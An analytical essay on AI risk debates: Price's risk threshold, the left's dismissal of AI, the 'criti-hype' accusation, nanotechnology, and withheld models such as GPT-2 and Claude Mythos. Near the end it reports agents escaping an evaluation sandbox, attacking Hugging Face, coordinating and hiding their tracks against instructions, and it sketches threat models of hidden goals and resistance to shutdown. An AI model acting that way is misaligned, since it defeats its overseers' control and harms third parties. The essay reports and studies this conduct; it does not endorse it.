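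Huw Price, a philosopher at Cambridge and Bonn, thought *Nature*'s dismissal of the danger was close to reckless. The title of *Big bang, low bar* (Price, 2024) comes from the risk-management rule that the more disastrous a possible failure would be, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. Price objected that *Nature* lacked the expertise to show that the danger was improbable enough to ignore. He did not claim that AI will cause a catastrophe.

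He explains the rule with the example of the Space Shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. The day before, engineers at Thiokol, which supplied the booster rockets' seals, warned that it was too cold to launch safely. NASA officials were appalled at the suggested delay, and Thiokol's managers overruled their own engineers. NASA's management had claimed to aim for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure. When the physicist Richard Feynman asked the agency's engineers, they estimated that the risk was closer to 1 in 100.

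Price suggests comparing AI with commercial aviation. Airlines operate roughly 100,000 flights a day, and he assumes about three serious accidents a year, or about one per 10 million flights. He offers this rate as a very crude upper bound on the risk that people should accept from a technology that could kill everyone. Even that bound is not very strict, because a 1-in-10-million chance of losing eight billion people amounts to an average of 800 deaths.

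Estimates from people in the field are far above Price's ceiling. The forecaster Nate Silver wrote early in 2025 that expert consensus put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5 to 10 per cent (Silver, in *It's time to come to grips with AI*). Five per cent is 500,000 times the ceiling. These figures are opinions, and nobody can check them against a record of past extinctions. But a critic who thought they were a thousand times too high would still put the risk well above the ceiling.

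Price answers two objections. The first is that engineers had objective probabilities for the shuttle, while nobody has any for AI. He replies that the shuttle had no large trials either, and that risk managers always have to work with contested expert judgements when doing nothing is itself a choice. The second objection, known as Pascal's mugging, is that if tiny probabilities count whenever the stakes are large enough, anybody can demand attention by inventing a large enough disaster. Price accepts this in general and would use expertise to filter such claims. He doesn't think the objection applies to AI, because serious people such as the computer scientist Stuart Russell have raised the alarm and the probabilities they claim are not tiny.

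Price acknowledges that leading scientists also disagree with Russell, but he replies that the two sides do not carry the same burden of proof. A criminal court accepts that some guilty people will go free because convicting an innocent person is worse. An emergency room treats many healthy people as possible heart attack patients because missing a real heart attack is worse. With extinction, the worse mistake is to ignore a real danger, so anyone who wants to dismiss it has to be very sure.

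Price's rule settles whether catastrophic AI risk deserves attention, but not how much. An agency that accepts the rule still has to choose between spending ten hours on that risk and thirty, and the rule doesn't resolve this because pandemics and nuclear war also meet its standard. Price answers that the same institutions should handle both kinds of AI risk, partly because rules made now will constrain what governments can do later. *Nature*'s editors could agree and still complain that the discussion focused too much on extinction.

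Price's rule does make people less likely to neglect a risk because they doubt it. Suppose a sceptic persuades a lawmaker that the chance of catastrophe is 1% rather than 10%. If the lawmaker reasons as Price recommends, the case for watching the developers remains almost as strong. Marcus reasoned the same way when he asked for preparations because of a 5% chance that he was wrong. Calling AI "overhyped" reduces scrutiny mainly when people take "unlikely" to mean "never", and Price complained that even the editors of a leading scientific journal had done so.

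### Has the left abdicated?

From 2024 the accusation increasingly concerned the left as a political movement. *My cover story in Jacobin on AI capitalism and the x risk* had already complained, from within the left, that the movement was giving up the chance to shape AI by not engaging seriously with it. Silver argued in 2025 that society benefits when the left, right and centre are all well informed about AI and active in debates over it.

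Dan Kagan-Kans made the fullest case in February 2026, in Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI*. He quotes articles in *The Nation*, *The New Republic*, *The New York Review of Books* and *N+1* that describe chatbots as only predicting or rearranging words. He traces the idea to Emily Bender, who, with Timnit Gebru and others, called language models "stochastic parrots" in 2021. Bender holds that a system trained only on the form of language cannot, even in principle, learn meaning. Kagan-Kans points out that no improvement in the systems could count against this claim. Readers who repeat it are taking a side in a dispute about what "meaning" is, though they think they are describing what AI can do.

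Kagan-Kans then turns to policy. If AI is fake, he argues, nothing needs to be done except to dispel the myth, and perhaps not even that, because the bubble will burst on its own. His best example is from *N+1*, which said in autumn 2025 that AI's improvement was already slowing and predicted that it would stall. Within weeks, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic released Gemini 3, GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.5, which he credits with making AI capable of changing daily life.

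He compares the magazines to conservatives who used to dismiss climate change. Carbon dioxide makes up only 0.04% of the atmosphere, which sounds too little to matter until one learns how it absorbs heat, and saying that AI "only predicts the next word" misleads people in the same way. The comparison is fair as a description of a bad argument, but it fits the politics less well, because people who played down climate change generally opposed regulating the fossil fuel industry, while many people who play down AI want the AI industry regulated.

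Kagan-Kans shows that prominent left-wing writers dismiss AI's abilities, but he does not connect the dismissal to a failed bill or a weakened rule. Some of his reporting is evidence against such a link. He finds politicians on the left much more alert than intellectuals, and Alex Bores, a New York assemblyman who was running for Congress on a platform of AI regulation, told him that constituents worry about AI's capabilities rather than dismiss them. People who take AI very seriously may also want to build it faster. Kagan-Kans says that nearly the whole American right agrees that AI is not fake, yet he finds the policies of the accelerationists and industrialists in the Trump administration alarming.

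Who is complaining also matters. Kagan-Kans opens with Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, who wrote that the left had "completely abdicated" its role in discussing humanity's long-range future. OpenAI would have little reason to employ someone who says this if it wanted only to be left alone, but it does gain if the left accepts its account of how important its product is. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge, who has spent decades trying to discuss advanced AI with left-leaning intellectuals, told Kagan-Kans that people regularly call him a useful idiot for Big Tech, an insult Ongweso had also used against Newton.

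Jesse Singal made a version of this argument in March 2026 in *AI Is Too Consequential For Half-Baked Lefty Critiques*. He writes that denial about AI is centred on the left. Society will need its strongest critics of AI there, he argues, because the left is supposed to care about corporate power and people who lose their jobs. He uses Anthropic's chatbot Claude to comment on his drafts and finds it a pretty good editor. To him, whether it "really" thinks is a fine topic for a bar but irrelevant to the labour market. His evidence is narrower than his claim, since he relies on his own experience, social media and a podcast interview with Bender and Hanna, and says he has not read their book.

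The writer Osita Nwanevu objected that whether AI can really think does bear on jobs, because it affects whether a system can be a doctor or only a doctor's tool, and so how many people it could replace. In *A Response To Critics Of My AI Article*, Singal answered that what matters is how many tasks AI does as well as a paid human, regardless of what happens inside it. He conceded that performing tasks is not the same as holding a job, which is close to the question Nwanevu raised. Another reader remarked that Singal, faced with an enormous economic change directed by the most powerful people alive, had decided that the problem was how the left talks about it. Examining the critics also takes time away from examining the companies, which is a difficulty for anyone complaining about lost scrutiny.

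The journalist Brian Merchant denies that critics have lost anything by calling AI overhyped. His article *Actually, the left is winning the AI debate* points out that polls routinely find Americans more concerned than enthusiastic about AI. Coalitions across the country oppose data centres, often successfully, and bills to restrain AI in New York, Colorado and California have found majority support. When striking actors and screenwriters demanded limits on studios' use of AI in 2023, the public supported them. Merchant credits much of this to left-liberal criticism of AI's effects on work, energy and artists' rights, but he concedes that AI executives also frightened people by announcing that they meant to automate everyone's job.

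Merchant's examples suggest that people can mobilise against AI without believing that it will become superintelligent. A screenwriter needs only to believe that a studio will use the software to cut her pay. But few of the campaigns he lists depend on the idea that AI is fake, and he doesn't believe that himself. When an interviewer for the Carnegie Endowment asked whether people who expect AI to flop might worry less about jobs, he replied that he would not go so far as to call it useless. The campaigns are therefore good evidence that criticising AI companies can increase scrutiny of them, but they tell us little about the effect of dismissing the technology.

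In *The politics and possibilities of ‘AI could kill us all’*, Merchant (2026) later described an episode that fits the scrutiny argument rather well. After Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and warned that AI could kill everyone, people who seldom talk about AI suddenly wanted to know how worried they should be. Merchant told them that AI would not exterminate humanity and that they should worry about the companies instead. Yet he also thought the idea of extinction might help fuel the movement against big tech. If he is right, high stakes attract attention, and a critic who convinces people that extinction is impossible loses some of that attention.

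Catherine Bracy, who leads an alliance of more than 40 left-leaning groups that work on AI policy in California, mostly sided with Kagan-Kans. In *The Critics are Right*, she says it doesn't matter politically whether AGI is near, because AI is already changing society. Dismissing AI is a liability because a movement can't build a programme around a technology it has conceded isn't important. Like Merchant, though, she says her side has made real progress on policy, and she attributes much of its gain in public opinion to the industry's bad behaviour. Her groups also have less money than their rivals, and she thinks they talk about governance when people want to talk about their children, their relationships and what it means to be human. If she is right, the left could still lose even if it took AI entirely seriously.

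Hayward (2026), in the British magazine article *Bernie Sanders, America's unlikely AI oracle*, makes the clearest attempt to link dismissal of AI to a lack of rules. He calls American debate on regulating AI sparse considering the dangers, and gives three reasons: sneering by "cultural leftists", salesmen who want investors' billions, and the difficulty of predicting the future. He does not say how much each contributes. Meanwhile, Transformer's *AI populism's safety problem* reports that Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez released a bill for a moratorium on AI data centres. By September 2026, a conservative magazine had published *The Left Is Right About AI*, in which Day (2026) urges readers not to let polarisation prevent careful thinking about AI.

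### Nanotechnology in 2003

None of these writers traces a weakened rule to a sceptic's writing. An older dispute comes closer to showing such a link, because a famous scientist dismissed a danger shortly before Congress changed the wording of a law.

In his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, the engineer K. Eric Drexler described "assemblers", molecular machines that would build almost anything by positioning reactive molecules precisely. He warned that self-copying assemblers might escape and consume living things, an idea that became known as grey goo. Richard Smalley, a chemist who had shared a Nobel Prize in 1996, argued in *Scientific American* in 2001 that such machines were impossible. An assembler's "fingers" would be made of atoms, so they would be too fat to fit into the space where a reaction happens and too sticky to release what they held. Drexler replied that his designs had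 no such fingers, and that the ribosomes in every living cell already build complicated molecules. *Chemical & Engineering News* published their final exchange of letters on 1 December 2003, in which Smalley accused Drexler and his circle of frightening children.

Smalley had federal nanotechnology funding to protect. He had lobbied for the National Nanotechnology Initiative, a research programme that President Clinton announced in 2000, and most of its money went to chemistry and materials science, not to assemblers. In 2003 the House of Representatives passed a bill that funded nanotechnology research and asked for a study of whether molecular manufacturing, Drexler's subject, was technically feasible. The final law, the 21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act, instead asked for a study of molecular self-assembly, a much less controversial process in which molecules arrange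 themselves into structures without a machine to place them. President Bush signed the act on 3 December 2003, and it authorised about $3.7 billion over four years.

The following year, the law professor Lawrence Lessig argued in *Wired* that supporters of the research wanted Drexler's idea dismissed because a frightening version of nanotechnology might cost them federal money. If the dangerous machines were impossible to build, there was no need to regulate them.

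The motive is plausible, but the record does not show that dismissal protected the funding. The House had already passed its bill by a large majority with the feasibility study included, so the study did not obviously threaten the money. Federal spending on nanotechnology had been growing since before Smalley's article appeared. His famous exchange of letters came out after both chambers had approved the final text, so it can't have influenced the wording, although his earlier attacks might have. Congress dropped the feasibility study but did not ignore the danger, since the act calls for a separate study of responsible development and lists self-replicating nanoscale machines as its first subject.

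Smalley may also have been right, since nobody has built a general-purpose assembler. The National Research Council, which carried out the studies, looked at Drexler's proposals anyway. Its 2006 report, *A Matter of Size*, found that nobody could yet reliably predict what such systems could do, and recommended funding experiments to find out.

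## Do warnings of danger serve the companies that build AI?

Lawrence Lessig suspected nanotechnology's supporters of playing down a danger to protect their funding. Many critics of AI companies instead suspect the companies of playing up a danger to gain money and influence. They often call such warnings criti-hype, although the word originally had a different target.

### From social media to AI

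Lee Vinsel, who studies science and technology at Virginia Tech, coined the term "criti-hype" in a 2021 essay, *You're Doing It Wrong*. He defined it as "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype", as quoted in Richard Seymour's Jacobin article *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026). Vinsel had noticed that critics of social media often credited the platforms with powers that the companies themselves claimed. The documentary *The Social Dilemma*, for example, made Facebook and its rivals look able to steer their users almost at will, which is roughly what advertisers hope to hear from Facebook. A critic who wants to alarm parents and a salesman who wants to impress advertisers can describe the product the same way, and neither has much reason to check whether the description is true.

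Sharma connects this to a distinction between "wishful worries", which concern a mythical version of a technology, and the "actual agonies" that the real one causes. Early drafts of the European Union's AI Act treated emotion recognition mainly as a means of mass manipulation, which was a wishful worry. Before the law passed, campaigners got lawmakers to deal with the harm that the software was already doing. Vinsel made a related complaint about his own colleagues in a 2024 essay, which NEPC's *Start Where the Pain Is* summarises. He wrote that academics who deplore the harms of technology tend to study the newest hyped inventions, which hardly anyone uses yet.

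The idea extended easily from social media to AI. Vice's *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All*, the announcement of a podcast about Vinsel's essay, already discussed the two together. In *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk*, Phillips (2026) names Emily Bender and Alex Hanna as perhaps the most vocal people to apply the idea to AI.

Vinsel was criticising outsiders who repeated what companies said, but in the AI debate people mostly use "criti-hype" for warnings by the companies' own executives and staff. Seymour applies it to Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned from Anthropic, and to Evan Hubinger, who still works there and puts the chance that AI causes human extinction in the next decade above 10%. People naturally ask about an insider's motives, while an outsider who repeats a sales pitch may only be careless. Seymour accepts that both men believe what they say but argues that their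 warnings help the industry anyway.

### Four ways a warning could pay

"It's just marketing" can mean several things, and each would need its own evidence.

| How a warning would help the company | What would show it |
|---|---|
| It advertises the product's power to investors and buyers | Valuations or sales rise after warnings by more than they would have risen anyway |
| It leads to licences or other rules that smaller rivals cannot afford | The company backs a particular rule, the warning helps to pass it, and it costs small rivals more in proportion |
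| It turns lawmakers from present harms to future ones | Lawmakers drop, delay or weaken a rule against a present harm, and would not have done so without the warning |
| It makes the company look like the responsible expert | Officials and journalists give the company more say, or leave it to regulate itself, because it gave the warning |

In every row, the difficult part is to find out what would have happened if the company had kept quiet.

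### Danger as advertising

Michael Serazio, who teaches communication at Boston College, argues in Fortune that warnings of AI danger help sell AI, whether or not the speaker intends it. In *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, Serazio (2026) reasons that what investors have paid makes sense only if the most valuable companies in history are selling the most powerful technology in history. In his view, nothing makes a technology sound more powerful than saying it could end the human race. "If AI can wipe out civilization", he writes, it can surely handle some emails. He allows that the risks may also be real.

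The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, applies the argument to AGI as a whole. It describes a mythology in which AGI is always about to arrive, which justifies spending ever more on data and computing power. OpenAI presented the promise and the threat together in its 2015 founding announcement, saying that it was hard to imagine how much human-level AI could benefit society and equally hard to imagine how much it could damage society. AI Now thinks that warnings produce a Streisand effect, in which trying to suppress something draws more attention to it. In its view, people who hear that AI is terrifyingly capable use it, and governments that hear this want to get it before China does.

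AI Now offers a precedent for exaggerated promises about AI. In the 1980s the Reagan administration spent a billion dollars on the Strategic Computing Initiative, a plan for broad advances in machine intelligence that drew on hopes for new weapons and anxiety about Japan. The plan failed by its own standards. This shows that a government can waste money on an exaggerated promise when it fears a rival, but not that a warning about the machines themselves would have raised the budget.

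The New Republic's *The AI Giants' Doomsaying Is Also a Sales Pitch*, from May 2026, describes how companies like Anthropic regularly warn of danger and then take in tens of billions of dollars. The sequence is real, but Anthropic was also releasing better models and signing up customers. Investors would have had enough reason to buy into such a fast-growing software business without the warnings.

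In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) wrote that there is no evidence that talk of existential risk caused hype or investment. Funding for generative AI did rise at the same time, to $25.2 billion, nearly eight times its 2022 level. But they think a simpler explanation is that ChatGPT caused both the investment and the alarm. The timing fits, since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, before the best-known open letters of 2023. Their explanation is more plausible, but they did not measure the effect of the warnings, which may still have contributed to the hype or investment.

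Financial economists have a standard way to test such a claim, called an event study. They work out how a company's shares usually move with the market and then see how far the price departs from that when the news arrives:

abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return)

Here β measures how strongly the shares usually respond to the market, and α is their average return when the market is flat. Suppose shares with a β of 1.5 and an α of zero gain 4% on the day of a warning, while the market gains 1%. The market accounts for 1.5 points of the gain, which leaves 2.5 points that the warning might explain. One such day would prove little, so a researcher would need many warnings, and would have to leave out any that came with a product launch. Coxon's resignation would be a fairly good one to include, since the company presumably did not choose the date.

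In autumn 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were still preparing to sell shares to the public, so neither had a public share price to study. Until they go public, a researcher would have to use the share prices of their suppliers or large investors, which move for many other reasons. Buyers would be easier to study. A researcher could describe the same product to two groups of purchasing managers, add a warning about extinction for one group, and compare how much each group would pay.

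Such an experiment could well find that warnings put customers off. Serazio himself calls AI deeply unpopular. He also studied more than seventy AI commercials and found themes common in advertising for office software, such as entrepreneurial empowerment and efficiency. If a company believed that warnings of doom sold subscriptions, it might be expected to use them in its advertisements. It might still think that such warnings attract investors, or that withholding a model advertises it, as critics suspected when OpenAI held back GPT-2 in 2019 and Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos in 2026. Nobody quoted here has tested the idea that warnings of danger raise valuations or sales.

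### Licences and smaller rivals

Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who co-founded the Google Brain research team, told the Australian Financial Review in October 2023 that some large technology companies would rather not compete with open-source AI models, which anyone can download and modify. He accused these companies of stirring up fear of extinction to win burdensome licensing rules that would damage open-source AI. He has also said that talk of extinction helped some companies raise money.

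This is the most traditional of the accusations, and Schneier and Sanders shared part of the worry. It is also the easiest to check, because a licensing rule has a text, a cost and a list of supporters, and lobbying records are better evidence of what a company wants than a chief executive's speech. But a rule's cost protects large companies only if it also falls on their smaller competitors. California's SB 53 keeps its heaviest duties for developers with large revenues, so its cost can hardly shut out a start-up. Warnings also don't reliably produce laws. As Swoboda and colleagues point out, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier California bill on catastrophic risk from the largest models, partly because he feared that it would burden the state's AI companies.

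### The tobacco comparison

In December 1953 the heads of several American cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York. Scientists had found evidence that smoking was deadly, and the government might act on it. The executives decided to call for more research rather than attack the findings directly, and for decades they argued that the evidence was not yet strong enough to justify regulation.

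Nicolas Kayser-Bril (2026) contrasts AI companies with other industries in *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, written for AlgorithmWatch, a European group that campaigns on automated decision-making. He writes that most industries copied the tobacco companies by casting doubt on the harms of their products, and that even the nuclear industry, which has had real catastrophes, has always minimised the risk. AI executives instead point to enormous harms that haven't happened yet. He thinks these warnings serve the same purpose as doubt did, because politicians who are busy with the end of civilisation have less time for discrimination, deepfakes and polluted information, all of which they were discussing when the warnings began.

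Kayser-Bril's best evidence concerns the European Commission, whose official 2021 list of AI's risks did not include the collapse of society. In September 2023 the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated a warning about extinction that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had signed that May. Seconds later she praised the voluntary rules that AI companies had designed in the United States. Within a few months, he says, she was pushing to weaken much of the AI Act.

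That is the right kind of evidence, since it involves a named official, a warning and a weaker rule, but it doesn't show that the warning led to the weaker rule. Von der Leyen may have wanted a weaker act for economic reasons, with or without the warning. ChatGPT had also come out between the Commission's 2021 list and her speech, and might have changed anyone's idea of what AI could do.

Kayser-Bril is less convincing about the open letter of March 2023, which asked for a pause in training the most powerful models. He notes that Elon Musk and the other executives who signed it did not pause, and suggests that the letter may have had another purpose. Their conduct is fair grounds for suspicion, but the Future of Life Institute, which published the letter, is a campaign group concerned with existential risk, not an AI developer. Kayser-Bril also doesn't claim to have found the equivalent of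 the Plaza Hotel. He thinks the executives more likely saw how well the story worked and went along with it.

The contrast with tobacco can also support the view that some warnings about AI are sincere. Cigarette companies denied that their product killed people because admitting it would have driven away customers and led to lawsuits. If industries nearly always play down their dangers, an industry that does the reverse may have found a clever new strategy, or some people in it may be frightened. The contrast isn't complete, since Kayser-Bril reports that experts for Meta and YouTube were still asking for more evidence in a trial about addictive design in March 2026.

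Ng and Kayser-Bril both distrust the warnings, but Ng fears that talk of extinction will bring too much regulation, while Kayser-Bril fears it will bring too little. They could both be right only about different laws, for example if the warnings led to strict licences for powerful models and also blocked rules against biased hiring software. Anyone who calls the warnings both a trick to get regulation and a trick to avoid it should specify which regulation they mean in each case.

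### The responsible expert

A warning can also improve the standing of the person who gives it. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* observes that Coxon was 27 and a fairly junior researcher, yet his posts set off an international panic. It complains that journalists hardly asked where his claims came from and assumed that the people who make the technology must know best. When the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC's *Newsnight* that a chance of extinction above 10% was "not unreasonable", the presenter could only reply "Wow. Oh my god." Bender objected to how news programmes were deciding who counted as an expert. People from the industry get a hearing whether they promise paradise or extinction, while critics are set apart as "sceptics".

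AI Now worries that claims about AGI diminish the standing of the people AI affects. If AGI is about to transform medicine, the people who build it seem to be the authorities on hospitals, and nurses seem to be merely affected by the change. But nurses know more than software engineers about where an automated alert would get in the way, and parents have a better claim than engineers to decide whether a school should scan their children's faces.

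Warnings of danger can easily lead to the claim that only the companies can keep everyone safe. O'Sullivan (2025), in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, attributes this claim to the industry's "prophets", along with the claim that superintelligence is inevitable. Belsunces Gonçalves finds a version of it among venture capitalists, who invest in AI safety or space colonisation and can then present an extreme gamble as an ethical duty. Seymour's Jacobin article explains that people inside a developer reason that if conscientious people don't build the dangerous technology, reckless people will, so the danger becomes the reason to build it.

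People do reason that way, and unlike an advertisement, the argument lets those who fear a technology work on it with a clear conscience. It can also persuade a regulator that stopping them would make matters worse. But it assumes that nobody can stop the reckless people either. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar accept the danger but reject that assumption, so if the warnings were meant to win politicians' trust, they failed with these two. Phillips reports that in September 2026 they announced plans for a bill that would permanently ban the development of superintelligent AI and have the government seek international treaties.

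Coxon gave up his job and accused both Anthropic and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely. Their warnings made the two men more prominent, but it is much less clear that they helped Anthropic or Google. *For 10 years I've listened to people say AI will kill us* (O'Connell, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly agreed with Coxon's assessment. Amodei may have been speaking candidly, and agreeing may also have helped him appear responsible.

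### The distraction argument, premise by premise

Swoboda and colleagues restate a popular complaint as a formal argument, which concludes that talk about existential risk distracts from the real harms AI causes today. The first premise is that such talk has four specific effects, and the second is that if it has those effects, it distracts from those harms. They then ask three questions about each effect.

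| Claimed effect | Does it happen? | Does talk of existential risk cause it? | Would it distract from present harms? |
|---|---|---|---|
| More hype and investment | Investment rose steeply | No evidence; ChatGPT is a simpler explanation | Not necessarily; money could go to both problems |
| Technology executives dominate policy debate and ask to regulate themselves | They are prominent, but so are academics, politicians and civil-society groups | More likely a result of the power they already had | It could |
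| Companies frame public debate around future risks | Limited evidence | Companies seem to use other tactics | To some degree, if the talk is abstract and plays down present harm |
| Politicians write bills about future AI | Recent laws suggest otherwise | The evidence points the other way | In principle |

The evidence for the last effect is fairly good. Newsom vetoed the bill on catastrophic risk but signed several on deepfakes and other fake content. President Biden's executive order on AI dealt with bias, disinformation, fraud and lost jobs. Both men had heard the warnings and still acted on present harms. But these examples are all American, and von der Leyen's conduct in 2023 seems to point the other way.

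The evidence about how companies frame the debate is thinner. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, called biased images from the company's Gemini model "unacceptable" and took the feature offline, but any company would apologise for a product that was attracting bad press. The more interesting example is from 2024, when whistleblowers from OpenAI complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission that the company had used restrictive agreements to stop employees from alerting regulators to safety risks. Swoboda and colleagues infer that OpenAI wanted less talk of harm, not more. But a company could welcome vague public talk about a future superintelligence and still fear a specific complaint about a product it sells now.

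The second premise assumes that attention is limited, so attention to future dangers must take away from attention to present ones. Swoboda and colleagues doubt this, citing work by Grunewald, who found in 2023 that searches about AI ethics had held steady or grown while talk of extinction increased, and that organisations in the field kept their funding. Survey experiments by Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi also suggest that the public can attend to both, although parliaments have less time to divide between them. Swoboda and colleagues concede that there may be some competition. For example, someone who worries about bias might put money into cleaning a model's training data, while someone who worries about losing control of the model might think that pointless.

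The way Swoboda and colleagues set out the argument also has a problem. Their first premise asserts all four effects together, so it is false if even one of them doesn't occur. A critic could drop the claim about investment and keep the one about legislators. Kayser-Bril's account of the AI Act, for instance, would be unaffected if no investor had ever paid more because of a warning. Swoboda and colleagues show that the general complaint is largely unsupported, but some company may still have used warnings about the distant future to avoid a rule.

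One author, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter. If readers should discount what Anthropic says about danger because of who pays the speaker, they should also discount this paper somewhat. They can also check its reasoning, which is easier to do with a philosophy paper than with a forecast.

### Warnings without a product to sell

People were giving these warnings before there was anything to sell. In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good described a machine that keeps improving its own intelligence. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out in 2014, a year before OpenAI was founded. Mark O'Connell, who spent months with Bostrom's circle and similar groups while researching a book, remembers AI at that time as basically an abstract idea. He did not believe the predictions then, but he did not think they were a sales pitch either.

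This shows that nobody invented the idea of AI doom to sell ChatGPT, but the idea may still be useful to the people who sell it now. The warnings also helped to create the companies. Seymour, drawing on the journalist Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI*, notes that fear of what AI could do was part of the justification for founding OpenAI as a competitor to DeepMind, which Google had bought. Obsolete's *My Cover Story in Jacobin* recalls that a few months before Sam Altman co-founded OpenAI, he said that AI would probably lead to the end of the world, "but in the meantime, there'll be great companies". The remark is hard to read as marketing, since the company did not yet exist, but Altman also seems to have seen no conflict between the danger and the business. Cal Newport, a sceptic, writes in *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm* of coming to think, from talking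 to people connected to the AI companies, that sincere futurist belief drives much of their irresponsible behaviour, more than the wish for a successful share sale.

Phillips replies that many of the people who call for precautions have no interest in the industry's success. His examples include Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, and the British government's AI Security Institute. Both are credible sources, but they don't support the claim that Seymour attacks. Bailey warned about the systems that banks depend on, and the institute works largely on cyberattacks and other catastrophic risks, which need not involve extinction. On extinction, Obsolete cites a 2022 survey in which nearly half of machine-learning researchers gave at least a 10% chance that advanced AI would lead to human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of control. But very few people who know a great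 deal about AI have no stake in it. Most researchers own no large share of an AI company, but they have careers in a field that becomes more important if AI could end the world.

None of this settles whether the warnings are true. Phillips brings up the boy who cried wolf, a story in which the wolf eventually comes. He says that people who suspect criti-hype still need to look at the evidence.

People who warn about superintelligence usually argue that a system might acquire a goal its makers did not intend, hide it, and resist being switched off. Seymour answers that a large language model has no more inner goals than a thermostat. Researchers speak of its "goals" because the word helps them predict its output, and in his view the doomsayers then mistake this convenient description for a real cause that can produce further goals. He is right that people often make this mistake, but a system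 can do damage without an inner life. A program that regularly acts to keep itself running, across many situations and with access to real tools, is a problem for its owners whatever they call the tendency.

The test case in September 2026 was the attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A swarm of OpenAI's agents had broken into its systems during an evaluation. Seymour argues that the agents did not rebel, according to *Il panico fa crescere i guadagni* (2026), Internazionale's Italian summary of his article. He says OpenAI had connected them to tools and relaxed their safety restrictions to see what they could do, and they carried out what it had set them up for. Phillips stresses that the agents got out of a closed test environment, worked together and tried to cover their tracks, although OpenAI had explicitly told them not to go online. Newport, who calls superintelligence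 a fairy tale, thinks the attack shows the kind of harm people should expect from the companies if they carry on as they are, "more cyber mayhem than catastrophic risk".

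## When a company calls its model too dangerous to release, is it right?

A company's warning about a model is easiest to test when the company withholds the model because of it. The company has to name the model and the danger, outsiders may get to examine the model, and the decision affects sales. Major developers have rarely done this. Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic’s unreleased AI model* mentions no case between OpenAI's GPT-2 in 2019 and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Five months after Mythos, OpenAI restricted part of GPT-6 Astra, then shelved the next version.

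When a company withholds a model, what the model can do, how dangerous it is and whether the announcement helps the business are separate questions. A model may be able to break into a computer network in a laboratory yet pose less danger than its maker says, because many real networks have people and software guarding them. The announcement may also attract customers, whether the danger is large, small or imaginary. So the company may still be marketing its model even if an outside test confirms the capability, and a rise in sales wouldn't show that it had invented the danger.

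### GPT-2 in 2019

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. The model was trained to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages, and on familiar subjects such as Brexit it wrote a reasonable passage about half the time. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI said it feared that people would use such a system to write misleading news, impersonate others online and mass-produce abuse, spam and phishing messages, so it published only a much smaller version. It called this an experiment, said it was not sure the decision was right, and admitted that other researchers had the skill to build a copy.

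In May OpenAI switched to what it called a staged release, publishing larger and larger versions and studying the effects of each. According to MIT Technology Review, the February version was 8% of the full size and the next was roughly a quarter. Selected research institutions got the bigger versions early. *How to Share Dangerous AI* reports that by August OpenAI had found no malicious use of the versions already available and knew of five other groups that had replicated the full model. The full model came out on 5 November, nine months after the first announcement, according to Synced (2019).

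Outside researchers confirmed that GPT-2 could do much of what OpenAI feared. A Cornell team asked people to rate the credibility of its text, and the full model scored 6.91 out of 10. A version half the size scored 6.72, and OpenAI took the small difference as a reason to release the full model. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies showed that extremists could adapt the model to produce propaganda for four ideologies. But OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It had seen some discussion of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing but no sign that anyone had done it, though it acknowledged it could not be aware of every threat.

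Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson later wrote in The Straits Times' *AI's doomsday hype highlights the dark art of marketing* that OpenAI eventually released GPT-2 and nothing happened, except that people became more curious about what the company was building. For GPT-2 itself, her account fits the evidence that OpenAI published. The most likely reason nothing happened is that the model wrote too unreliably to be worth a spammer's trouble. OpenAI thought misuse would become more likely as such systems grew more coherent, and predicted in August 2019 that the problems of large models would "grow, rather than diminish, over time".

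At least one of OpenAI's fears about GPT-2 was realistic, though early. OpenAI had warned that someone could fine-tune the model on Amazon reviews and have it write new ones to match a chosen star rating. Five years later, the FTC's complaint against Rytr was about fake reviews.

OpenAI lost no sales by delaying GPT-2's release, because it was giving the model away. It got a great deal of attention, and its first and last announcements about GPT-2 both ended by inviting readers to apply for jobs. No one knows how much that attention was worth.

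### What Anthropic claimed about Claude Mythos Preview

Dario Amodei and Jack Clark, who helped write the GPT-2 announcement, later co-founded Anthropic. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and declined to sell it to the public. Anthropic said the model had found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The company expected other developers to reach the same level soon, and warned that the consequences for economies, public safety and national security "could be severe".

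Anthropic instead set up Project Glasswing, which let selected organisations use the model to find and fix flaws in their own software. Apple, Microsoft and the bank JPMorganChase were among the first partners, and more than 40 other organisations got access.

Anthropic was calmer in its *System Card* (2026), the long technical document it published the same day. It concluded that catastrophic risks "remain low" and said its safety policy had not required it to withhold the model. It was worried about a wave of hacking, not human extinction. People who treat the Mythos announcement as another prophecy of doom are responding to a claim that Anthropic did not make about this model.

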